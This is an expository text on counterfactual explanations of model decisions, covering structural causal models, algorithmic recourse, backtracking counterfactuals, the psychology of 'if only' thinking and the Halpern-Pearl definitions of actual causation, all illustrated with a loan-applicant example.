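The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed an alternative that uses equations, building on models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s. A structural causal model has background variables, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, and a set of equations that say how each of the other variables results from its direct causes and its background. For the loan applicants, a simple (invented) model is

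$$I := U_I \qquad\qquad D := 0.2\,I + U_D$$

where $I$ is income, $D$ is debt, and $U_I$ and $U_D$ are the background variables. The sign := means that the equation works in one direction only. Each extra £1,000 of income leads to £200 of extra debt, but a change in debt has no effect on income.

To suppose that a variable had a different value, Pearl replaces its equation with that value and leaves the other equations alone. This is an intervention, written $do(I = 40)$. It has the same role as Lewis's miracle, but the model specifies exactly what changes and what stays the same. Pearl considered his account and Lewis's essentially equivalent if the most similar world is the one that requires the fewest replaced equations.

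Answering a counterfactual question about a particular person takes three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Work out the background from the facts. The applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, so $U_D = 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 4$.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for income with $I := 40$.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the equations with the same background. Her debt would be $0.2 \times 40 + 4 = 12$, so her score would be $40 - 2 \times 12 = 16$.

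The bank would still have refused her, so "you would have been approved had you earned 40" is false, even though the program would have approved a form with an income of 40. At any income $I$, her debt would be $0.2I + 4$ and her score $0.6I - 8$, so she would need an income of about £46,700 to be approved.

Abduction makes the answer specific to her. She owes £4,000 more than her income would predict, perhaps because of an old student loan, and she would still owe that extra £4,000 if she earned more. The average applicant has an income of £40,000 and a debt of £8,000, so the average background term is 0. Someone who knew only that an applicant earned £40,000 would therefore predict a debt of £8,000, a score of 24 and an approval.

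### Recourse by intervention

*Algorithmic Recourse* uses this framework to argue that lenders should not present the closest counterfactual as advice. Instead of searching for the closest input, its method searches for the cheapest set of interventions, $A$:

$$\arg\min_{A} \; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_A) = y'$$

Here $x_A$ is the person's list of features after the interventions and all their effects, which the three steps above give.

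A person who changes only the features a counterfactual mentions will generally end up with the predicted features only if none of the features she changes affects any other. "With a debt of 5 you would have been approved" meets this condition, because paying off £5,000 leaves her income at 30. "With an income of 40" does not, because raising her income also changes her debt, so she would have to act separately to keep her debt at £10,000. The explanation doesn't mention this second intervention, which may be difficult or costly.

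The same problem affects advice that takes account of a person's limits. Suppose again that the applicant can raise her income by at most £5,000 and pay off at most £3,000. An income of 34 and a debt of 7 would satisfy the bank and seem within her reach. But if she pays off £3,000 and her borrowing otherwise responds to income as before, her debt at an income of 34 will be 7.8 and her score only 18.4. Even at an income of 35, she would score only 19. This calculation treats the repayment as an additive intervention, which adds a term to an equation without replacing it. *Algorithmic Recourse* allows both additive interventions and those that replace the equation. Its example of an additive one is insulin, which a doctor can add to a patient's blood without switching off the body's own regulation.

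Effects between features can also make recourse easier. In one of the paper's examples, a lender adds a person's salary to five times her bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. If she changes one feature and the other stays fixed, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 also raises her balance to $28,000, which is enough. A causal model also helps with features that a person cannot change directly, such as a credit score. A search that forbids changes to the credit score would not account for the improvement a higher salary could bring.

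The paper also compared the two approaches for 50 people whom a model had classified as risky borrowers, using German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the closest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By the paper's measure of effort, actions taken from the closest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the easiest interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The new method could not have done worse by this measure, because it searches all permitted actions, including those the old method would recommend. The figures therefore show only how large the difference can be. They also depend on the causal model being right, and the paper estimated that model's equations by fitting straight lines to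 the data.

### What if the causal model is wrong?

The loan example assumed that an extra £1,000 of income leads to £200 of extra debt. This number can't be worked out from the applicant's form. The table shows the income she would need under other assumptions that are also consistent with her actual income and debt.

| Effect of an extra £1,000 of income on debt | Income needed for approval |
|---|---|
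| £500 more | No income is enough |
| £200 more | £46,667 |
| £100 more | £42,500 |
| None | £40,000 |
| £300 less | £36,250 |

If the bank assumed £100 and the true figure was £200, it would tell her to earn £42,500 and then refuse her with a score of 17.5. The bank may not be able to work out the true figure from data on other applicants either. Income and debt might rise together only because both increase with age, in which case a pay rise alone would not increase her debt.

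*Algorithmic Recourse* says the main limitation of its approach is that people rarely know the true causal model. It adds that ignoring causes doesn't avoid the problem, because advice taken straight from a closest counterfactual also relies on a causal model, the one in the fourth row of the table, where features have no effect on each other. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), says that a wrong model can recommend actions that take too much effort or don't work. One of its two remedies is to estimate the average effect of an intervention on people similar to the applicant. This requires less causal knowledge, but the average can be wrong for someone with unusual debts.

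A bank that only wants to explain its program doesn't need a causal model of the world. The statement "our program would have approved a form with an income of 40 and a debt of 10" is true in every row of the table. But the bank can't honestly offer this statement as advice without at least adding "if your debt stays the same".

### Objections that a causal model only partly answers

Barocas and colleagues question whether feature changes adequately describe what people can do. They consider a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more might move to a better-paid job, but this resets her length of employment, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a pay rise in her present job, both features improve, so she needs a smaller rise than the explanation suggested. An explanation that mentions only income does not warn her against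 changing jobs.

A causal model could represent this case if it included the job change as an action that affects two features. *Algorithmic Recourse* recognises such actions but leaves them for later work. The lender would still have to know which actions are open to each person, how long they take and what they cost. Scaling features by their spread in the data does not provide this information. Barocas and colleagues add that the scale could differ between lenders, so an extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another, depending on their data.

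Changes that would help a person get a loan can also affect the rest of her life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance would be unwise to stay in her current one to lengthen her employment record, while a pay rise would benefit her well beyond the loan. To account for these effects, the lender would have to collect far more data about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because lenders offer explanations to give people more control over their lives, yet tailoring them would require invading people's privacy.

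Some of their objections concern the lender's model, so a causal model of the applicant would not remove them. If the lender's model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, an applicant who stays in a job to improve their chances can stay too long. The explanation may also concern the wrong outcome. For example, "you would have got the loan with an income £5,000 higher" may refer to a loan at a high interest rate when the applicant wants a cheaper one.

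### Do counterfactuals give causal understanding of the model?

Some critics think counterfactual explanations fall short even as accounts of the model. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed methods that work without access to a model's internals. They concluded that these methods have no basis in a formal theory of causation, and that the major ones provide "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships". They argue that explanations need causability, meaning they must give a human expert a specified level of causal understanding.

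That verdict seems fair for causes in the world but too harsh for causes of the model's output. According to the philosopher James Woodward, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables stay fixed. If we change the income on the form from 30 to 40 and keep the debt at 10, the output changes from "refuse" to "approve". The stated income is therefore a cause of the program's refusal, however income and debt are related outside the program. Any valid counterfactual that changes one feature passes this test. One that changes several features passes if we treat them as a single variable, though some of them may be unnecessary.

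*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes a program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, because more of the patients scanned there had the disease. A counterfactual that removed the machine's traces from an image could change the diagnosis. It would correctly identify a cause of the output, which would be very useful to an engineer, but the choice of machine has no effect on whether a patient is ill. Boge and Mosig note that one could in theory test a counterfactual on the real object by making the suggested change and checking whether the object's true class changes too. This is rarely possible in medicine, since nobody can alter one part of a patient's tissue to match an edited image.

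A stronger criticism is that counterfactual explanations leave out causes, as when the bank mentions only debt. An applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal needs to know every cause, including features that matter only in combination. A complete search would ignore distance and test every group of features. With 20 features there are 1,048,575 groups, most with many possible values to try. Many of the causes it found would be useless as advice because they would change the output only at values the applicant could never reach. A short list of nearby, achievable changes would be more useful to an applicant who wants a better decision.

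### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Interventions are used to work out what would happen if something changed. Sometimes people want to reason in reverse and ask, "If the bank had approved me, what would have been different about me?" *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general formal account of this reasoning. In a deterministic world, the laws and initial conditions together determine everything that happens, so a different event would require either a broken law or different initial conditions. Lewis and Pearl chose to break the laws, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background conditions.

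The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. If we imagine that the first rifleman had not shot, an intervention changes only his action, so the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies. With backtracking, the first rifleman could have held his fire only if there had been no signal and no court order, so the second rifleman doesn't shoot either and the prisoner lives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard neither answer as the correct one, and cite experiments in which people switched between the two readings depending on context.

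Usually, many different backgrounds could have led to the supposed outcome, so the method needs a way to choose between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a backtracking conditional, which gives the probability of each alternative background $u^*$ given the actual one $u$. One option makes closer backgrounds more probable:

$$P_B(u^* \mid u) \propto e^{-d(u^*, u)}$$

The first of the three steps, abduction, now uses both the actual facts and the supposed fact to update the probabilities of pairs of actual and alternative backgrounds. The second step sums over the actual backgrounds to get probabilities for the alternatives alone. The third step, prediction, then uses the original equations without an intervention. To explain a model's output, one supposes the desired output and finds the features that would most probably have accompanied it.

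In the loan example, suppose we measure distance by squared changes and treat a £10,000 change in background income as equal to a £2,000 change in background debt. If the bank had approved the applicant, she would most probably have had an income of about £41,500 and a debt of about £10,800. Her higher income would have added £2,300 to her debt, while her background debt would have been £1,500 lower. With the same weights but no causal link between income and debt, the closest counterfactual is an income of £38,600 and a debt of £9,300.

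"Earn more and owe slightly more" would be odd advice, but it makes sense as a description of how an approved version of this applicant would have differed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore recommend interventions for recourse, and suggest backtracking for explanations that help people understand, diagnose or contest a decision. The alternative cases in backtracking obey all the laws of the causal model, which *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) calls causal compliance. As a result, they also tend to stay closer to realistic data.

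Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge, because it uses only the values that the equations jointly produce from each background. It therefore can't show the direction of causation. If two variables are always equal, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or both may have a common cause. All three models give the same backtracking counterfactuals but different predictions about what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Backtracking can also fail to give any answer, as when we ask what would happen if these two variables differed. No background could make them differ, whereas an intervention can set one of them to a new value.

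The contrast with Lewis is less sharp than it appears. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that Lewis-style accounts based on closest states can allow backtracking, depending on which states count as close. It also shows that holding more variables fixed moves an account gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it.

In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, De Aguas and Jullum (2026) develop a similar idea for explanations. They consider full backtracking too permissive because it lets every background variable change, including irrelevant ones. In their version, the user chooses a scope, the set of background variables that may differ. For the loan, if only the background of income may differ, the answer is an income of £46,700, as with an intervention on income. If only the background of debt may differ, the answer is a debt of £5,000. The answer of £41,500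 and £10,800 comes from allowing both to differ.

De Aguas and Jullum tried this on US census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. When only the background of education could change, on average 99.6% of the alternatives that gave a favourable prediction involved more education. But 77% also involved longer working hours and 63% a different occupation, because education affects both in the causal model. These percentages depend on a causal graph that they took from earlier work and did not establish from the data.

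The results also depend on how closely the alternative background must resemble the actual one. For 200 people with an unfavourable prediction, the average probability that an alternative education background would make the prediction favourable was 7.6% when the alternative was independent of the actual background. The probability fell to 3.2% when de Aguas and Jullum set the similarity parameter to 0.9, where 1 would make the two backgrounds identical. Observational data cannot determine the right setting, because nobody observes the same person with two backgrounds. De Aguas and Jullum therefore recommend justifying the choice on scientific grounds or reporting results for a range of settings.

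## Which alternatives to reality do people imagine?

Someone must choose a distance measure, a list of permitted changes or a scope before an algorithm can search for counterfactuals. People who think "if only..." after something goes wrong tend to imagine changing the same few things, even without a formula. Psychologists have studied these choices since about 1980, mostly by giving people short stories with bad endings and asking how things could have turned out differently.

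### The simulation heuristic

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people answer many questions about events by running something like a mental simulation. They start from a situation, perhaps with one detail changed, and notice how easily it leads to a particular outcome. The more easily it does, the more likely or closer to happening the outcome seems.

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's stories, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Of the students who read this, 96% thought Tees would be more upset, even though both men had expected to miss their flights and both did. They argue that it is easier for Tees to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than for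 Crane to imagine arriving half an hour earlier.

Another study examined which details people change. In its story, a bank executive called Mr Jones is driving home from work. He brakes hard for an amber light that he could have driven through, and when he sets off again, a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car and kills him. In one version, Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he took his usual route but left early to do some household chores. About 60 students read each version and completed the thought "If only..." as his family might. The table shows the counts of their first answers.

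| What the students changed | Unusual route, usual time | Usual route, unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The truck driver's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 (83%) replaced an unusual route or time with the usual one. Kahneman and Tversky borrowed terms from cross-country skiing to describe the kinds of changes people make. A downhill change removes something surprising, an uphill change adds something unlikely, and a horizontal change replaces one arbitrary value with another that is just as likely. Uphill changes were fairly rare, and no student made a horizontal one, such as writing that Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier.

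Few students removed the truck driver, although he was the obvious cause of the crash. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people mostly change whatever they are focusing on, which here was Jones. They tested this with a version of the story that described how the driver, a teenager named Tom, had quarrelled with his father and grabbed the car keys from a table. Among students who answered as Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, usually by imagining that someone had put the keys elsewhere. Only 28% of those who answered as Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

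### Norm theory

*Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) offers an explanation of why people more easily imagine unusual events happening differently. (This is the psychologist Dale Miller, not the Miller who surveyed research on explanation for computer scientists.) They argued that after an event happens, it brings alternatives to mind, some remembered and some newly imagined. The event seems abnormal if people easily think of alternatives that differ from it, and normal if they mostly think of similar events.

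An event that seemed improbable beforehand can still seem normal once it happens. Suppose a restaurant guest tastes the soup and winces, and then another guest tries it and stifles a cry. An onlooker may not have expected the second reaction, but it will seem normal to her because it reminds her of the first.

Mutability is how easily people imagine an alternative to a given event. According to norm theory, exceptions are highly mutable because they bring the usual case to mind, while the usual case rarely brings exceptions to mind. Kahneman and Miller also found that effects are more mutable than their causes. They gave people a list of weightlifters' body weights and best lifts in which the last pair of numbers didn't fit the pattern. Of those who corrected one number, 86% changed the lift.

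The theory also predicts that a misfortune feels worse when its causes are abnormal. In one test, a man who almost never picks up hitchhikers and a man who often does each pick one up and get robbed. Of 138 people, 88% expected the man who broke his habit to feel greater regret. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated the test with 342 Americans and got 92%. For a similar story about car accidents on a usual and an unusual route, they got 81%, compared with 82% in the original test.

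Another well-known result did not replicate. Participants in a 1986 study recommended over $100,000 more compensation for a man shot during a robbery if it happened in a shop he rarely used. Kutscher and Feldman repeated the study twice, with 342 people each time, and found no significant difference in compensation. They had to reconstruct the story because the 1986 paper did not include it. Their participants did expect the man to feel more regret if he had gone to the unusual shop, by about half a standard deviation. This effect was much smaller than in the hitchhiker story, perhaps because each participant read only one version of the robbery, while the hitchhiker story presented two men side by side, which draws attention to the one difference between them.

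### What people tend to change

*Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026), a review of research on the imagination, describes several patterns in what people change when they imagine alternatives to reality. They tend to turn exceptional events into normal ones, and to change controllable events more than uncontrollable ones and actions more than inactions. They also tend to change the first event in a causal chain, but the last event in a sequence of causally unrelated events.

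The preference for normal events depends partly on what the normal event would have led to. Dixon and Byrne (2011), in *"If only" counterfactual thoughts about exceptional actions*, described a card player who usually bets €10 but this time bets €20 and loses. In one version, he would have lost whatever he bet, so a smaller bet would only have reduced his loss. In a group of 30 people, 43% imagined him placing his usual €10 bet and 10% imagined a €30 bet. In another version, a €30 bet would have driven out the only opponent with better cards, and he would have won. This time 67% imagined the €30 bet and 10% the €10 bet, although €30 was just as unusual for him. People may therefore imagine Mr Jones taking his normal route partly because they believe it would have got him home safely.

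To test controllability, Girotto and colleagues used a story about a woman who can win chocolates by solving a multiplication problem in her head in 30 seconds. She chooses between two sealed envelopes, one with an easy problem and one with a hard problem, and gets the hard one. Byrne reports that people tended to say "if only she had chosen the other envelope". They could have imagined her having more time or a pen and paper instead, but she had no control over those.

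Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) varied controllability in stories where one event caused a bad outcome and another made it possible. When only one of the two events was controllable, people more often imagined changing that one. McCloy and Byrne (2000), in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, found that among controllable actions, people imagine changing inappropriate ones more often than appropriate ones.

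Girotto and colleagues found that people who fail at a task tend to imagine changing things outside their control, unlike people who read about someone else failing. *Do episodic counterfactual thoughts focus on personally controllable action?* attributes such conflicting results to whether people brought about the situation themselves. It reports that this has more effect on whether they imagine changing something about themselves or about others than on whether they imagine changing something controllable.

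The classic evidence on actions comes from a story about two investors. Mr Paul considered switching his shares to another company but kept them, while Mr George switched. Both would have been $1,200 better off if they had done the opposite. Kahneman and Miller report that 92% of 138 people expected George to feel greater regret. This story also presents two people side by side. According to Kutscher and Feldman, a 1997 study by N'gbala and Branscombe found a similar effect with such a comparison, but only a very weak one when each participant read about one person. Regret is also an indirect measure, because participants in these studies did not have to say what they would change.

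The order of events affects which one people imagine changing. When each event causes the next, people tend to undo the first, which removes the later ones too. For example, if a puncture makes a driver late, so she speeds and the police stop her, people tend to undo the puncture. When the events are independent, people tend to undo the last one. *Counterfactual thinking: The temporal order effect* (Walsh and Byrne, 2004) discusses a game in which two players win only if they pick cards of the same colour. If the first picks black and the second picks red, either player could have changed the result by picking the other colour, but people usually imagine the second player doing so. Kahneman and Miller found the same tendency when they asked people to replace one letter in the pair XF, and most replaced the F.

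### Two possibilities in mind

In Byrne's theory, people understand a counterfactual by thinking of two possibilities from the start, the imagined case and the facts. "You would have got the loan if your debt had been £5,000 lower" should make them think of both a lower debt with an approval and the actual debt with a refusal, whereas "The bank refused you because your debt was too high" should make them think only of the actual debt and the refusal.

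Some of the evidence comes from the conclusions people draw. Suppose someone hears "If Abi had pressed the button, the machine would have stopped", and then learns that it didn't stop. People are more likely to conclude that Abi didn't press the button than if they had heard "If Abi pressed the button, the machine stopped". According to Byrne's theory, the counterfactual has already made them think of the case in which she didn't press it and the machine kept going.

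People tend to look at pictures of what they are thinking about, so researchers can use eye movements to study what people imagine as they listen. Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019), in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, played short stories to Spanish students while they looked at four pictures. One showed oranges and pears, another showed the same fruit crossed out, and the other two showed different fruit, with and without a cross. When the students heard "if there are oranges, then there are pears", they looked more at the oranges and pears and less at everything else. When they heard "if there had been oranges, then there would have been pears", they also looked more at the crossed-out oranges and pears, from about 0.65 seconds after the start of the word "oranges". The same pattern appeared without instructions to look at the matching picture, and when printed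 words replaced the pictures.

However, individuals varied widely around these averages. Of the 41 students analysed in the two experiments with pictures, 21 looked only at the oranges and pears when they heard the counterfactual, just as they did for the factual sentence. Another 11 looked only at the crossed-out picture, and 9 looked at both. Orenes and colleagues reasonably treat a look at the crossed-out picture as a sign that the person has thought of the facts, since the sentence doesn't mention an absence of fruit. The 21 who looked only at the fruit may have thought of the facts without looking at the crossed-out picture, or may have imagined only the oranges and pears, as some rival theories say people do. An earlier review, Kulakova and Nieuwland's *Understanding Counterfactuality* (2016), found that tests given after people had understood a sentence consistently supported the idea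 that people think of two possibilities, but it found no direct evidence from measurements taken during comprehension.

The claim about "because" is harder to test with eye movements. Orenes (2021), in *"Looking at" Negation*, compared sentences such as "Because he was hungry, he ordered a salad" and "If he had been hungry, he would have ordered a salad". She points out that the first sentence mentions exactly what happened. Someone who looks at the word "salad" may have understood the sentence or may only be matching the word to what they heard.

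If counterfactuals bring two possibilities to mind, they should require more mental effort. According to Byrne, people have to hold both possibilities in memory, suppress the facts while they think about the alternative, and switch attention between the two. In one study she describes, people who wrote a diary entry about fictional events gave far more causal explanations, such as blaming a lack of new friends on missing a party next door, than counterfactual ones. This fits the prediction, but causal explanations may just be the more usual way to describe a day. Some studies also found that people briefly slow down when they read counterfactuals, though Orenes and colleagues note that this may depend on the method.

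### Better and worse outcomes

After a bad outcome, people more often imagine how things could have gone better than how they could have gone worse. In an experiment that Kahneman and Miller describe, people saw the hands of two card players and changed one card to alter the result. A significant majority strengthened the losing hand rather than weakening the winning one.

Psychologists have proposed that imagining a better outcome can help people prepare for the future, and that imagining a worse one can bring relief. A student who thinks "I wouldn't have failed the exam if I hadn't spent so much time socialising" may decide to socialise less next semester. Someone who walks away from a car crash may feel relieved when she thinks that it could have killed her. But thoughts of a better outcome don't always bring regret, and thoughts of a worse one don't always bring relief. The idea that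 imagining a better outcome helps people prepare is also hard to reconcile with the finding that people who fail at a task imagine changing things they can't control, because those thoughts give them nothing to do differently next time.

People also use counterfactuals to influence each other. In Dixon and Byrne's example, a speaker can blame the victim by saying "if he'd worn his seatbelt, his injuries would have been minor", or offer consolation by saying "even if he'd worn his seatbelt, he still would have been injured".

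Explanations of loan decisions mostly concern better outcomes, because most people who ask for them were refused. But an approved applicant with an income of £100,000 and a debt of £20,000 might want to know that the bank would have refused her if her debt had been above £40,000. That would tell her how much more she could borrow before it affected her chances. The formula for the closest counterfactual covers both cases, since the desired output $y'$ can be either decision.

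### Comparison with the formal criteria

Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, recommends using the counterfactuals people create as a guide to which ones will help them understand AI systems. Some of the formal criteria already resemble human preferences. For example, Dixon and Byrne's participants switched to the €30 bet when it would have won the game, much as a search for valid counterfactuals accepts only inputs that give the desired output.

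Controllability resembles actionability, because both favour changes within a person's power. But people judge controllability by looking back, while actionability concerns what someone can do next. An applicant who borrowed £5,000 for a car last year could have chosen not to, so "if only I hadn't bought the car" comes easily to mind, even though she may be unable to pay off the £5,000 now.

Proximity matches human thinking less well. The size of a gap does matter to people, since Tees's five minutes seemed closer than Crane's thirty. But none of the students mentioned the smallest change that would have saved Mr Jones, which was arriving at the junction a few seconds earlier or later. A search for the closest counterfactual could easily return that change.

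The distance formulas don't measure exceptionality. Suppose two applicants each have an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000. One has owed about that much for years, while the other usually owes £5,000 but borrowed another £5,000 last month to repair her roof. The second applicant can easily imagine her debt being £5,000 lower, because it nearly always is. Yet the formulas give both applicants the same explanation, because they use only the current figures. Dividing by the median absolute deviation doesn't help, because it doesn't reflect a person's own habits. The usual distances are also the same in both directions, whereas Kahneman and Tversky argued that an exception is psychologically closer to the norm than the norm is to the exception.

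Plausibility comes closer to capturing what people treat as normal, because it favours inputs that are common in the data. But what is common among other people can differ from what is normal for the person concerned, as the hitchhiker story shows. In Kutscher and Feldman's replication, 95% of participants thought that almost never picking up hitchhikers was the more common behaviour in society. The man who often picked them up was therefore the unusual one, but 92% expected more regret from the man who had broken his own habit. Kutscher and Feldman cite another study in which social norms mattered more, so the relative importance of personal and social norms may vary with the situation. To take personal norms into account, a lender would need each applicant's financial history and a distance measure that counts a return to the applicant's usual debt as a smaller change than a move away from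 it.

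## How do people use imagined alternatives to judge what caused what?

The simplest theory of how people identify causes is that they ask whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. Lewis started from this test, which lawyers call the but-for test. The refused applicant's income of £30,000 and her debt of £10,000 both pass it, because a large enough change to either figure on the form would have got her the loan.

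The but-for test fails when each of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a stricter bank approves only people who earn at least £40,000 and owe at most £5,000. The applicant fails both requirements, so she would still have been refused if she had met just one of them. By the test, neither her income nor her debt caused the refusal, which can't be right because nothing else did.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a harder case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet people still call her throw the cause. A better test has to count Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's.

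### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Philosophers use the term actual causation for what caused a particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, defined it with structural causal models. Their main idea is that an effect need not depend on its cause in the actual situation, as long as it would under certain other circumstances. At the strict bank, the applicant's income counts as a cause because it would have determined the decision if her debt had been £5,000.

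This needs some restriction, because Billy's throw would also have decided the matter if Suzy hadn't thrown. Halpern and Pearl revised their restrictions once, and Halpern's later version is the simplest. It allows us to hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. A set of facts $X = x$ is then an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. Both $X = x$ and the event really happened.
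2. For some set of other variables $W$ (which may be empty), if we hold $W$ at its actual values and change $X$ to some other value, the event doesn't happen.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions.

To apply this to the bottle, Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits it. Billy's rock didn't, because the bottle had already shattered. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. But if we take away Billy's throw, the bottle shatters whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

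At the strict bank, income and debt meet the second condition only together, so the cause is the pair, and each factor is part of a cause. Under the older versions, each factor is a cause by itself, which is closer to how people talk. Halpern replies that everyday "causes" often correspond to parts of causes, and that his version can distinguish a case where either factor was enough from one where both were necessary.

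When a program's input features don't affect each other, holding features fixed adds nothing to the definition. A cause of an output is then a group of features that could change the output, provided that no smaller group within it could. At the original bank, debt and income are separate causes. The counterfactual with an income of 32 and a debt of 6 changes both, but the pair is not a cause, because a larger change to either feature alone would have been enough.

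Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and says the best one can do is show that it is useful. Whether a definition counts something as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions "by far the most influential accounts of causation out there", but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's original account.

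In one difficult case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee after an assassin has decided not to poison it. Most people deny that the antidote caused the person to survive. Under Halpern's version, the antidote is part of a cause, together with the assassin's change of heart. To exclude it, he suggests requiring the imagined situation to be at least as normal as the actual one.

### Simulating what would have happened

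These definitions give yes-or-no answers, but people often treat causation as a matter of degree. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) presents a model meant to predict these graded judgments. It assumes that people have a rough mental equivalent of a video game's physics engine, which lets them imagine removing an object from a scene and predict, with some uncertainty, what would happen.

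The model works in two steps. It first tests whether an object was a cause at all by removing it and checking whether the outcome would have differed in any detail, including exactly when and where it happened. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same instant, each rock counts as a cause, because the bottle would have shattered slightly differently without it. This test would not help with the strict bank, where the refusal would have been the same in every detail.

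The next step is to ask how much of a cause it was. The most important consideration is whether the outcome would have happened at all:

$$P_W(C \rightarrow e) = P(e' \neq e \mid S, \text{remove}(C))$$

Here $C$ is the candidate cause, $e$ is the actual outcome, $S$ is everything that happened, and $e'$ is the outcome after removing $C$. The formula gives the observer's confidence that the outcome would have been different without $C$. The full model also considers whether $C$ affected how the outcome came about, whether $C$ would have been enough to produce the outcome without the other causes, and whether $C$ would still have produced it if things had gone slightly differently.

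Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, in *Eye-tracking causality*, tested the main idea with 18 video clips of colliding billiard balls. In each clip, ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. The clips varied in how close B came to the other outcome, and in how close it would have come without A. The analysis included 30 people in three groups of ten. One group judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Another judged whether A caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so, with no mention of what would have happened without A. The third judged only what B did, such as whether it completely missed the gate.

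The counterfactual group's average ratings predicted the causal group's with a correlation of 0.92. The more certain people were that B would have missed without A, the more strongly the other group agreed that A caused B to go in. How narrowly B actually went in or missed made no difference to the causal ratings.

The eye movements suggest that people imagined B's path without A even when nobody asked them to. Before the collision, 23% of the causal group's rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 22% for the counterfactual group and 6% for the group that judged the outcome. In the causal group, the model fitted the ratings better for people who looked at this path more often (a correlation of 0.79, though across only ten people).

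Because these looks came before the collision, they were, strictly speaking, predictions of what would happen without A. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and the causal group might have just remembered their predictions when they gave their ratings. Stronger evidence comes from pairs of clips in which the balls moved in the same way but what B would have done without A differed. In slides on this work, Gerstenberg reports average agreement that A prevented B from going through as 89.7 for one clip and 9 for its counterpart. For "caused", the averages were 86.7 and 18.6. Such large differences would be hard to explain with a theory based only on what the balls actually did.

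### Why people single out one cause

A forest fire needs both oxygen and lightning, so both pass the but-for test, but people say the lightning caused the fire. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and check how strongly each factor correlates with the effect. Nearly every forest they imagine has oxygen, whether or not it burns, while lightning makes much more difference to whether there is a fire.

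In an example game, a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. In the first box, 1 ball in 10 is green, and in the second, 9 in 10 are blue. She draws a green ball (event A) and a blue one (event B), and wins. Suppose people ignore what she drew and imagine each draw again using these probabilities. In 100 imagined rounds, she would on average draw both colours 9 times, only green once, only blue 81 times, and neither 9 times.

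If she needs both colours to win, she wins 9 of the 10 rounds with a green ball and none of the 90 without one, a difference of 90 percentage points. She wins 9 of the 90 rounds with a blue ball and none of the 10 without one, a difference of 10 points. The correlation with winning is about 0.94 for green and 0.10 for blue. If either colour is enough, green barely matters, because she usually has a blue ball anyway. She wins all 90 rounds with a blue ball but only 1 of the 10 without one, and the correlations reverse to about 0.10 for green and 0.94 for blue.

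People's judgments show the same reversal. Morris and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, varied the probabilities of two events that could produce an outcome. When both events were necessary, people rated an event as more of a cause if it was unlikely and the other was likely. When either event was enough, they rated an event higher if it was likely and the other was unlikely. This reversal is hard to explain if people always prefer abnormal causes, as they would on Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, where something is more of a cause if the world without it is more normal.

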